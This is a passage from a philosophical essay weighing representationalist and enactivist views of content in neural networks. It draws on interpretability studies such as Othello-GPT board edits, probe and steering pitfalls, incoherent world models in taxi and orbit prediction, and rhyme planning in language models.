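The curve is useful because 150 counts on a straight line would have to be very close together or spread over an enormous range. It also lets the model compare the count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count to line up each count with a slightly larger width, so they respond strongly just before the line is full. Several of these heads, each with a different offset, together estimate how many characters remain.

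Interventions confirmed that the model uses this structure. Removing the dimensions that carry the count made predictions much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also found inputs that work like visual illusions. In files that record changes to code, the symbols "@@" mark a point where it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted these symbols into ordinary text without changing the line's length, some counting heads attended to them as well as to the last line break, and the symbols disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. They also distorted the model's answers when it had to compare two lengths explicitly.

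A representationalist can explain both errors by saying that the model misrepresents a length. This explanation is good because it connects two tasks with different outputs. An enactivist can connect them too, since both tasks depend on attention heads that the symbols disrupt. On the enactivist's account, the heads fail to do what training shaped them to do, and no state of the model is false. Both sides would expect the symbols to disrupt any other task that relies on the same heads.

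### A direction in two dimensions

A small invented example shows what each kind of measurement can establish. Suppose developers train a network to classify descriptions of mushrooms as "eat" or "avoid", with "avoid" for poisonous ones. One of its layers has only two units, so each description produces a point (h₁, h₂).

Two poisonous mushrooms produce (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two edible ones produce (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 2) for the poisonous pair and (0, 0) for the edible pair, so the difference between them is

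d = (4, 2).

This shows that the activations for these four mushrooms differ along d. It doesn't show that the difference holds for other mushrooms.

To read a new mushroom, a researcher can measure how far its point lies along d from the midpoint between the averages, (2, 1):

s = d·(h − (2, 1)) = 4h₁ + 2h₂ − 10.

A positive score means "poisonous". A description that produces (3.5, 1.5) scores 7, and the mushroom it describes is poisonous. If the method keeps working on new mushrooms, position along d covaries with being poisonous. The network may still make no use of this covariation.

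The researcher then takes an edible mushroom at (0.5, 0.5), for which the network outputs "eat". Adding d moves the point to (4.5, 2.5) and changes the output to "avoid", but the part of d that causes the change may not be the part that the probe mainly read. Suppose the later layers use only h₂ and output "avoid" whenever it is above 1. Adding (0, 2) would then change the output and adding (4, 0) would not, although h₁ supplied 6 of the 7 points in the successful reading.

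A researcher who tests the units separately can say that h₂ covaries with poison and controls the output. She has still not shown that h₂ is true or false of the mushroom.

### Two properties that nearly coincide

Now suppose that cap colour matches toxicity in 95% of the 1,000 mushrooms in the data: 475 are poisonous and red, 475 are edible and not red, 25 are poisonous but not red, and 25 are edible but red. Suppose also that the two units respond only to colour, with an average of (4, 2) for red caps and (0, 0) for the rest.

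A researcher who looks for a "poisonous" direction will get these averages:

poisonous: 0.95 × (4, 2) + 0.05 × (0, 0) = (3.8, 1.9)

edible: 0.05 × (4, 2) + 0.95 × (0, 0) = (0.2, 0.1).

The difference is (3.6, 1.8). This vector has the same direction as the one she would have found for "red" and is only 10% shorter. Adding either vector to the edible mushroom at (0.5, 0.5) changes the output to "avoid". If a probe along this direction identifies red caps perfectly, it identifies poisonous mushrooms with 95% accuracy.

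A researcher might label a feature "red" because that label fits better than the alternatives. But if a feature's content is always whatever fits best, the disjunction problem returns, because each apparent error becomes a reason to change the label. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which researchers labelled "transit infrastructure", responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and also to wormholes. Its response to wormholes could be a mistake, or the label could be too narrow.

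A better experiment would use the 50 mushrooms that are either red and edible or poisonous and another colour. The network outputs "avoid" for the red ones and "eat" for the others, so its state depends on colour, although the developers trained it to avoid poison. If training determines the content, the state means "poisonous" and is false of the edible red mushrooms. If the content is the property that the state responds to, it means "red" and is true of them. As with the frog and the lead pellet, more data would not solve the problem, because both interpretations fit every activation and output.

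Describing the network's calculation exactly would not solve the hard problem of content either, because even a device like Egan's adding machine has more than one interpretation. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin points out that such a machine's states can also stand for American presidents in order of office. Under that interpretation, 7 + 9 = 16 becomes a function that takes Jackson (7th) and Harrison (9th) to Lincoln (16th).

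### When the method supplies the result

In the mushroom example, the measurements themselves were reliable. Real methods can also find features that a network does not use, or that training did not put there.

A powerful probe may learn to do a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If a probe does as well on the random labels as on real grammatical ones, its success may reflect its own capacity to memorise. Researchers therefore look for a large gap between the two scores.

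Sparse autoencoders raise a similar worry. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to transformers with random weights and found features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models. Since a random network has learned nothing, some of this interpretability must come from the text or the autoencoder. Beckmann and Queloz cite this work as evidence that autoencoders may pick up statistical artefacts. An interpretable list of features is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature still stands because it also passed a causal test.

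Researchers can test for whole algorithms as well as single features. One algorithm for adding two-digit numbers records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 requires carrying, while 18 + 11 does not. A researcher takes the activations that supposedly record the carry when the network computes 18 + 11, and patches them in when it computes 27 + 64. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should fall from 91 to 81.

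Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. If the equation holds for all the relevant interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues think that what a state represents depends partly on which algorithm it helps to carry out. They warn that researchers who allow too many kinds of translation will have to accept too many claims about representation.

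In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for it if the translation between them can use any reversible function, however complicated. They also tested language models on working out who receives a gift in a short story. With a powerful enough translation, models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of test cases, although they cannot do the task.

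This is possible because the activations preserve almost everything about the input. A powerful translation can compute from them which story the model has read, and then produce activations that lead to the desired answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the translation performs. Restricting translations to linear ones prevents this, and in the gift task linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But the restriction assumes that networks encode features linearly, and Haiku's character count shows that they don't always. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

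Even linear translations can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found one that made the model Pythia-1b appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether a sentence was about a man or a woman. The translation had joined a direction that distinguishes the sexes to an unrelated direction that controls the verb, much as d combined h₁ and h₂ in the mushroom example. They also found an apparent carry feature in Llama-3.1-8B, and interventions on it changed the model's sums as predicted. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it could hardly have been relying on them.

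These results support doubts about whether a network uses a particular feature, but not the stronger claim that no feature has content, because researchers can detect the failures with better causal tests. In genuine subject-verb agreement, for example, the direction that separates the inputs lines up with the one that controls the output, whereas in the parasitic cases the two were at right angles. Even if every method worked perfectly, the hard problem of content would remain, as the mushroom example shows.

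### Whether steering makes sense without content

Representationalists have a positive argument from steering. Williams and colleagues describe content as the external condition that "makes sense of the cascade of causal interactions between vehicles". A purely numerical description of the Golden Gate Bridge feature would list the inputs that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. Those inputs would include English phrases, Japanese phrases and photographs, which have no physical property in common but are all connected to the bridge. A researcher who knows this can predict what the feature will do in a new conversation, which she could not do from a list of past cases.

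The argument shows that a useful description of the feature has to mention something outside the model, but it does not yet show that the description has to include accuracy conditions. An enactivist can say that the feature covaries with mentions and pictures of the bridge and makes the model more likely to talk about it. This description yields the same predictions about new conversations as one that includes accuracy conditions. If training gives networks Ur-intentionality, the enactivist can add that the feature is directed at the bridge.

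A representationalist can use steering to argue that the feature has accuracy conditions. During steering, the feature is strongly active even though the user asked about hamburgers. If its content is "this text is about the Golden Gate Bridge", the state is false, and the later layers process this false information correctly. This explains why the model's answers are fluent and relevant to the bridge but wrong, and it locates the fault in the altered state rather than in the later layers.

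The feature's content might instead be the instruction "talk about the Golden Gate Bridge", which can be followed or ignored but cannot be false. Beckmann and Queloz point out that training makes a network distinguish between inputs only where this helps it choose between outputs. The feature therefore both distinguishes inputs and helps choose outputs, and its effects under steering are consistent with its content being either a claim or an instruction. Steering is good evidence that a state matters to a model's behaviour in a way that involves the bridge, but much weaker evidence that the state is a claim.

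### Whether theories of content assume what they should explain

A representationalist could appeal to a theory of content to decide whether a feature's content is "poisonous" or "red", or whether it is a claim or an instruction. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that existing theories cannot explain how a system comes to have any content.

Wu separates covariation from statistical encoding, in which a state compresses regularities in data, as a network's activations do. Both differ from what Wu calls content-manipulable representation, which is close to representation in the thick sense but has a stricter condition on error. An error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement.

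Wu objects that theories of content begin with systems that already have states with content. Teleosemantics, for instance, can explain a state's content only if other parts of the system already use that state as a guide to something, and Wu thinks the origin of this kind of organisation needs explaining. Enactivists avoid the problem for basic cognition, but they face it when they explain how cognition with content begins.

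Wu argues that some starting points for an explanation are worse than others, in response to the possible objection that every explanation has to start somewhere. Geneticists could explain inheritance with genes before anyone knew what genes were made of, but nobody could explain the first replicator by assuming that replication was already happening.

The complaint against teleosemantics seems too strong. A teleosemanticist can describe the frog's tongue system in purely causal terms, without assuming that it treats any signal as being about anything. Wu would ask why states used in this way count as representations at all. The question is fair, but it is the hard problem of content again, and a theorist who says that accuracy consists in the right kind of use and history has at least offered an answer.

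Wu thinks that language models may perform well without ever acquiring content. As evidence, Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when the statistics of text didn't match the structure of a problem. These studies tested much weaker models than today's, and Wu notes that such results cannot prove that models lack content.

Researchers can save a neural network at every stage of its training, which they can't do with an animal. In one of the language models that Sutter, Minder and colleagues examined, the ability to work out who receives the gift began to appear around training step 3,000. As training continued, simpler translations were enough to match the model to the algorithm. A representationalist should be able to say which changes during training give the model's states accuracy conditions, and why a slightly earlier version lacked them. The answer may be that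 content comes in degrees, as usefulness and reliability do.

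## World models in networks trained to predict sequences

The effects of the Golden Gate Bridge feature fit either a claim or an instruction, and it is hard to tell which by studying one feature alone. A board game offers a better test, because the state of one square matters only in combination with others. A world model is internal structure that tracks the state and rules of a domain and helps to produce behaviour in it. Representationalists have a stronger case that a network has a world model if its internal states combine as the squares of a board do. The rival explanation is that the network relies on a bundle of heuristics, separate rules of thumb that each work in limited circumstances.

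### A network that saw only moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place each disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can alter squares far from the one where the disc was placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and nothing in its input indicated that the squares form a grid. One version learned from about 140,000 tournament games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction of the random-game version was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17%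 for the tournament version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorizing games cannot explain this success. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, only a little better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong on the trained network and about 26% wrong on an untrained one.

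Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful probe might recover the moves from the activations and compute the board from them. The comparison with an untrained network makes this less likely, since that network also preserves some information about the moves. But an intervention provides better evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board.

### Editing one square

The position after one move shows what an edit should do. Suppose black opens with D6 (row D, column 6). Black now has discs on D4, D5, D6 and E5, and white has only E4. White can trap a black disc by playing C4, C6 or E6, so a good network gives these three moves nearly all the probability.

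To edit the position, a researcher runs the network on the move and stops partway through its layers. She then shifts the activation vector x in small steps until the probe reads D5 as white instead of black. Each step has the form

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss for the edited board and α sets the size of the step. She repeats this at every later layer and then reads the network's predictions.

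With a white disc on D5, C6 becomes illegal because it no longer traps anything, D3, D7 and F5 become legal, and C4 and E6 remain legal. If the network uses the edited board, it should drop one move from its predictions and add three. No game can reach this position, because black cannot play D6 without turning D5 black, so the network cannot have learned this response from examples.

Li and colleagues made 2,000 edits of this kind, half of them to boards that no legal game could reach. For each edit, they counted as errors the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. After the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Its original predictions, scored against the same edited boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors.

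They also edited each square of a board in turn and measured how much each edit raised or lowered the network's score for its top move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that affected this score were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on tournament games, many other squares affected it too, as we would expect of a network that learned from players trying to win.

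An edit at one layer is not enough. In one case Li and colleagues turned C4 black, and the next layer turned it back. The change lasted only once they had repeated the edit at further layers.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was not linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear code in the same network by relabelling each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

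A little algebra explains the difference. Let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc's colour is then

c = t·m,

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add its inputs together but cannot multiply them, so it fails to recover the colour even if the activations encode both t and m perfectly.

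The linear code also made editing simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could change a disc by adding a single vector at each layer. These edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) recreated the linear probes and also achieved nearly perfect edits.

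Researchers can thus be wrong about how a network organises its information, which is good evidence that the organisation is real. It is weaker evidence that each state has one correct content. On black's turn, a state that covaries with "mine" covaries equally well with "black". Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could say that it represents distance non-linearly, or that it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer, which is close to Egan's view.

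### A patchwork of local rules

The probes show that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board, but not how. Researchers who analysed the network trained on random games in 2024 found many narrow rules. One unit in an early layer becomes active if the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then shifts the code for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a mistake if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct it. The unit does not apply the same rule to other parts of the board.

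The same researchers found about 600 units in the later layers that each respond almost only to board arrangements that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the network computes the board with a set of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

The design of a transformer makes some patchwork likely. A person following a game updates the previous position after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a whole game, one for each move. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

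The line between a bundle of rules and a model is not always sharp. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* analyses flipped discs using rules that share one form, in which a run of a given number of discs in a given direction ends at a given square. A complete set of such rules would be Othello's own rule for flipping discs, written out case by case. One possible distinction is that a model should be simpler than a list of cases. Beckmann and Queloz describe networks that first memorise their training examples and much later start to generalise, often suddenly. Measures of a network's internal complexity tend to fall at the same time, as if the network had replaced many stored cases with a rule.

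Othello-GPT also has ways to predict moves without the full board. From about the middle of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left. Yet editing the network's board code still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99, so the network seems to combine a usable board code with shortcuts.

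### A street map that cannot exist

Predicting legal moves is, on its own, poor evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that chooses a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

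They therefore test whether a network treats a position alike however it arose. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that the network allows after a sequence s, where it allows a token if it gives it a probability above 1%. If s₁ and s₂ lead to the same position, a coherent model requires

L(s₁) = L(s₂).

If they lead to different positions, the two sets should differ in the right ways.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Some learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and some from random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the transformers predicted were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

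The networks did much worse when Vafa and colleagues compared different routes to the same place, or forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. They also ran both tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks:

| Training data | Same position, same continuations | Valid sequences with a 10% chance of a random detour at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 8% |
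| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% |
| Tournament Othello games | 0% | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 98% | 97% |

To show what was wrong, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They kept every intersection in its true place and added a false street only when a route required one. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers above other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain why the network's map was so inaccurate.

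The comparison of routes is a strict test, because a network fails on a pair of routes if even one of 30 sampled continuations includes a turn that it allows after one route but not after the other. The routes were also random walks, which a network trained only on shortest paths had never encountered. This only partly excuses the failures, since a driver with a good map could cope with an unfamiliar route. A better objection is that the network with the impossible map completed 97% of its journeys even when each turn had a 50% chance of a random detour. Its incoherence did not make it fragile in the way that the networks trained on shortest routes were.

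The Othello results support Li and colleagues' main claim, since the network trained on random games behaved almost exactly as a true model of the game would. The network trained on tournament games did not, although probes could read about 90% of its squares correctly. A network may therefore not use a board state consistently even when probes can read it.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on one sequence of planetary positions from each of 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

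They then trained it further, on examples of the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned the law should need few examples to apply it to new cases. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to describe the network's answers on five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they gave a simple method direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

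This is good evidence against a Newtonian model, but not against every model. The simulated planets did not attract one another, so each moved in an ellipse, as Kepler described, and a network could predict its path without computing a force. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model that the researcher specifies. They also cite work from 2023 in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design, recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

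Their test on Othello is harder to interpret. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks further on 100 examples and checked how they extended the labels to other sequences of moves. A transformer already trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to different sequences that led to the same board. It also tended to give the same label to different boards with the same legal moves. Yet its earlier training helped a great deal with tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour had more discs. It did this with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained network given the same further training.

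If a network treated all boards with the same legal moves as identical, it would soon predict illegal moves, because such boards usually allow different moves later in the game. Li and colleagues' network, trained on random games, does not make this mistake. The 2025 study used other networks, but the two sets of results are compatible if a network uses the full board to predict moves while new training draws most easily on the features closest to its output. Goldstein and Levinstein cite further evidence that networks track more than the next token. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on symbols from a source with hidden states and found that the activations encoded the probability of each hidden state, including information that mattered only for later symbols.

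### From small networks to large models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the Othello experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports that they learn similar board features. The board code is therefore not peculiar to one small network. But these models learned from Othello moves, so the result does not show that a language model forms equally good models of what ordinary text describes.

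The tests of general-purpose models in this line of work are small and out of date. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it gave consistent answers about which further clues were possible in only 21% of cases. In 2025 they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that these were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor.

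Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Current models also learn from text that states Newton's law outright, and they can work through a problem in writing before they answer, so a small network's failure to discover the law from orbits is weak evidence about them. But a model of any size can give legal answers and yield accurate probes while treating the same situation inconsistently. The claim that a large model has a coherent world model therefore still needs evidence from edits, detours or new tasks. Millière and Buckner similarly warn that good performance on a task is only fallible evidence of competence.

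### What the edited board shows

Editing Othello-GPT's board supports a stronger conclusion than steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. The effect of making D5 white on the output depends on the other squares. It makes D3 legal because there is a black disc on D4, and it would not do so if D4 were empty. The state of D5 is therefore easier to interpret as a premise, which supports a conclusion only together with other premises, than as an instruction to play a particular move. Representationalists can reasonably call this structural representation, by which they mean that the relations between the network's states match those between the squares of a board, and that its predictions depend on these relations.

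Anti-representationalists can accept these relations too. They would say that training produced a causal state with many parts, which we describe as a board because its parts vary as the squares of a board would. A representationalist would say that the edited network falsely represents D5 as white and correctly computes which moves follow from that, while Hutto and Myin would say that the researcher has put the network into the state that a white disc on D5 would have produced. Under either description, we should expect D3, D7 and F5 to become more likely.

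The network undid the edit to C4. The activations for earlier moves were still unedited, so the next layer could compute the state of the square again from them. An anti-representationalist does not need the notion of a false state to explain this, even though the network may seem to have noticed an error.

Representationalists also have to say what the state would be true or false of. A computer generated the random games, so no physical disc ever lay on D5. The state might be about an abstract position in the game, or only about the list of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which permits some sequences and excludes others. They doubt that modelling such a game shows that a network can model physical processes.

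### Whether incoherence favours enactivism

The taxi and orbit results count against inferring a coherent model from good predictions, but they do not directly support enactivism. A representationalist can say that the taxi network has a poor map of Manhattan. People who give good directions may also sketch streets that could not fit together, and we do not conclude that they lack beliefs about the city.

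However, Vafa and colleagues drew the impossible map from the network's routes, not from anything they found inside it, and their method always produces a single map. The network may have no map, only many separate dispositions to turn one way or another. In that case, representationalists could not appeal to a structure that matches the whole street plan. They could still argue that the network represents its current intersection, which probes can usually read.

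Local rules do not exclude content either. The unit that responds to A4, B4 and C4 depends on information about whether particular squares hold discs, and a representationalist can treat each piece of that information as a small representation. Conversely, Egan's adding machine is coherent even though an observer supplies its numbers. So whether a network's states form a coherent model is a separate question from whether they have content.

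Hutto and Myin's account did not predict either outcome and could accommodate both. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito's account of learning as habit formation fits a patchwork better than a board that researchers can edit one square at a time. The clearest prediction came from the view that networks learn only surface statistics, and the edits to unreachable boards are strong evidence against that view in the case of Othello.

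### Results that would count against each side

Some anti-representationalists claim that a system performs a task without any inner stand-in for what it deals with. For a particular network, this claim is false in the thin sense of "representation" if the network's behaviour depends on a coherent code and continues to follow that code in new situations. Othello-GPT nearly meets this standard. A successful edit to its board code does not rule out that the network could predict legal moves without the code, so a researcher could strengthen the case by deleting the code and showing that the network then stops predicting legal moves.

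Hutto and Myin claim that such a code needs no content. Refuting this claim would require a case in which content explains behaviour that structure and causes do not. The Othello experiments do not provide one, and it is hard to see how any experiment could, because if a false state affects a network differently from a true one, it does so through causes that Hutto and Myin can also describe. New board codes therefore would not refute their view, but for the same reason they cannot cite a network's incoherence as evidence for it.

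The world-model reading is easier to refute. It would be wrong about a network if deleting the board code left the network's legal moves intact, much as deleting the apparent carry feature in Llama-3.1-8B barely affected its sums. It would also count against the reading if turning D5 white removed C6 from the predictions without adding D3, D7 and F5, because the network would then be using the disc's color to rule out one move but not to allow the others. A network with a coherent model of Othello should also make the same predictions for the same position, whatever the order of the moves that led to it. The random-game network does this, but the tournament network does not.

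## Reasoning about what is absent or abstract

Othello-GPT's inner board tracks a position that the moves in its input have already produced. People and animals also deal with things that are elsewhere, have not happened yet or do not exist. In *Doing without representing?*, the philosophers Clark and Toribio (1994) argued that anti-representationalists had no explanation of this ability.

Clark and Toribio called a task "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent or abstract. A thing is absent in their sense if it sends no signal that could guide behaviour, like a train that leaves this evening. It is abstract if its signals are too varied or messy to guide behaviour directly. The pope's belongings are a standard example, since his ring and robes share no visible property that marks them as his.

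One of their cases concerns macaques. A macaque that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, and others avoid fighting an animal they have seen grooming her, even long afterwards. The argument runs:

1. The macaques act on information about past grooming and about fights that have not happened.
2. Nothing in their present surroundings supplies this information.
3. So it seems that they must carry it in inner states that stand in for what is absent.

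Clark and Toribio meant this as a challenge rather than a proof, and they allowed that someone might one day explain memory and planning without representations. But a robot that avoids walls can sense the walls, so we learn little from its success about tasks where there is nothing to sense.

### Three replies

Suppose a woman has to walk around a sideboard to cross her hallway. After somebody removes it, she still follows the same curve in the dark. Degenaar and Myin point out in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* that she may be doing what she did before. If she could avoid the sideboard without representing it, its removal does not give her a representation of it.

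Degenaar and Myin treat imagination the same way. Many psychologists think that picturing something partly re-enacts seeing it. Both use many of the same brain areas, and people who picture an object make some of the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it. Making random eye movements disrupts the mental image. Degenaar and Myin argue that if seeing has no content, re-enacting it need not have any either.

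They are right that absence alone cannot make a state true or false, but it does change what an explanation of the behaviour has to include. The sideboard can guide the woman's steps while it is there, but once it has gone, some lasting effect it had on her must guide them. The example also involves only a habit, whereas someone working out how to get past a sideboard due for delivery tomorrow has no old movement to repeat.

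Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, describe planning as skilled activity that extends over time. A man who has to catch the 17.30 train across town looks at his watch, leaves his office, locks the door and walks to the station. The train is absent for most of this time, but at each stage he responds to something present while getting ready for what comes next. They see this as a far more complex form of what a bacterium does when it searches for sugar.

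Memory is harder for them to explain. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro described picturing his childhood home, down to the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall, with nothing around him to prompt the memory. Kiverstein and Rietveld suggest that he pretends to do what he would do if he were looking at the poster. Critics object that he would need an inner model of the house to guide the pretence. Kiverstein and Rietveld answer that what matters is how a person's patterns of readiness to act covary with the opportunities in their surroundings. But those patterns are states of the person, and here they operate in the absence of the house, so they look like representations in the thin sense. Kiverstein and Rietveld also allow that Shapiro might misremember, but they do not explain what would make this an error about the house. They describe their proposal as a framework, not a full account.

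The third reply targets step 2. Facchin argues in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that even if a thing sends no signal, something else nearby often carries information about it. A first-time visitor to Milan can get from the airport to the cathedral, 60 kilometres away, by following signs and asking people. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, and some wasps leave chemical marks where they have already searched. Even macaques may not need to remember the hierarchy, because they display rank in obvious ways and close allies tend to stay near each other.

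Facchin is an anti-representationalist, but he stresses that he wants only to remove one argument for representations in the visitor's head, not to show that there are none. He shows that step 2 needs checking case by case. However, Clark and Toribio were answering people who rejected representations in general, and a few cases in which the surroundings do not help would be enough to challenge that view. Facchin sets dreaming aside as exceptional, but an exception can refute a universal claim. This objection has less force against Hutto and Myin, because they accept that language-dependent thinking has content.

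Facchin also argues that representationalists should regard the challenge as already met. Most of them think that the eye receives ambiguous information, since a ball casts the same image as one twice as large and twice as far away. By that standard, ordinary seeing is representation-hungry, yet Clark and Toribio concede that simple robots coordinate sensing and movement without representations. A representationalist can answer that this concession applies to wall-avoiding robots but not to human vision, which solves much harder problems.

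### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models allow a cleaner test of step 2, because researchers know exactly what is in a model's surroundings, namely the text so far. Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

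Interventions showed that the model used these features. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The words before it also changed. After a line about the moon's gentle light, the model had written about a peaceful night, but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

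*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* includes this last effect in its definition of planning. Under this definition, a model plans only if an inner state helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models do this in simple cases. For example, features for "accountant" make them write "an" rather than "a", and ablating those features changes the output. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones rarely plan far ahead.

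In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for planning in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word a model would write, on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did much better than a probe one token later. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

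They then patched in activations from a first line with a different ending, to see whether the model would switch to the new rhyme. Patching at the line break worked up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, although probes could decode the rhyme at the line break in the largest of these models. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in them. *What's the plan?* also reports that steering can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many different models.

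Facchin's point about the surroundings fits most of these models well. The word that sets the rhyme is still in the text, and the models use the activations at that word instead of the copy of the information at the line break. Gemma-3-27B does use the copy. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. But their test measured only the rhyme, so it does not show that Gemma prepares for a particular word the way Haiku does.

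Even Haiku's "rabbit" state need not be true or false. In the 30% of cases where the line did not end with the injected word, a representationalist could call the state a false prediction or an intention the model failed to carry out. Hutto and Myin could call it an unfulfilled readiness, like that of the walker who expects another stair.

### Moves that nobody has made

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues tested whether the neural network in the chess program Leela looks ahead. They studied the network alone, without the search procedure that normally tries out moves. The network processes each square much as a language model processes a token, so they could alter its activations one square at a time. Altering activations on certain squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe also predicted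 the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The intervention matters more because it shows that the network used information about later moves to choose the current one.

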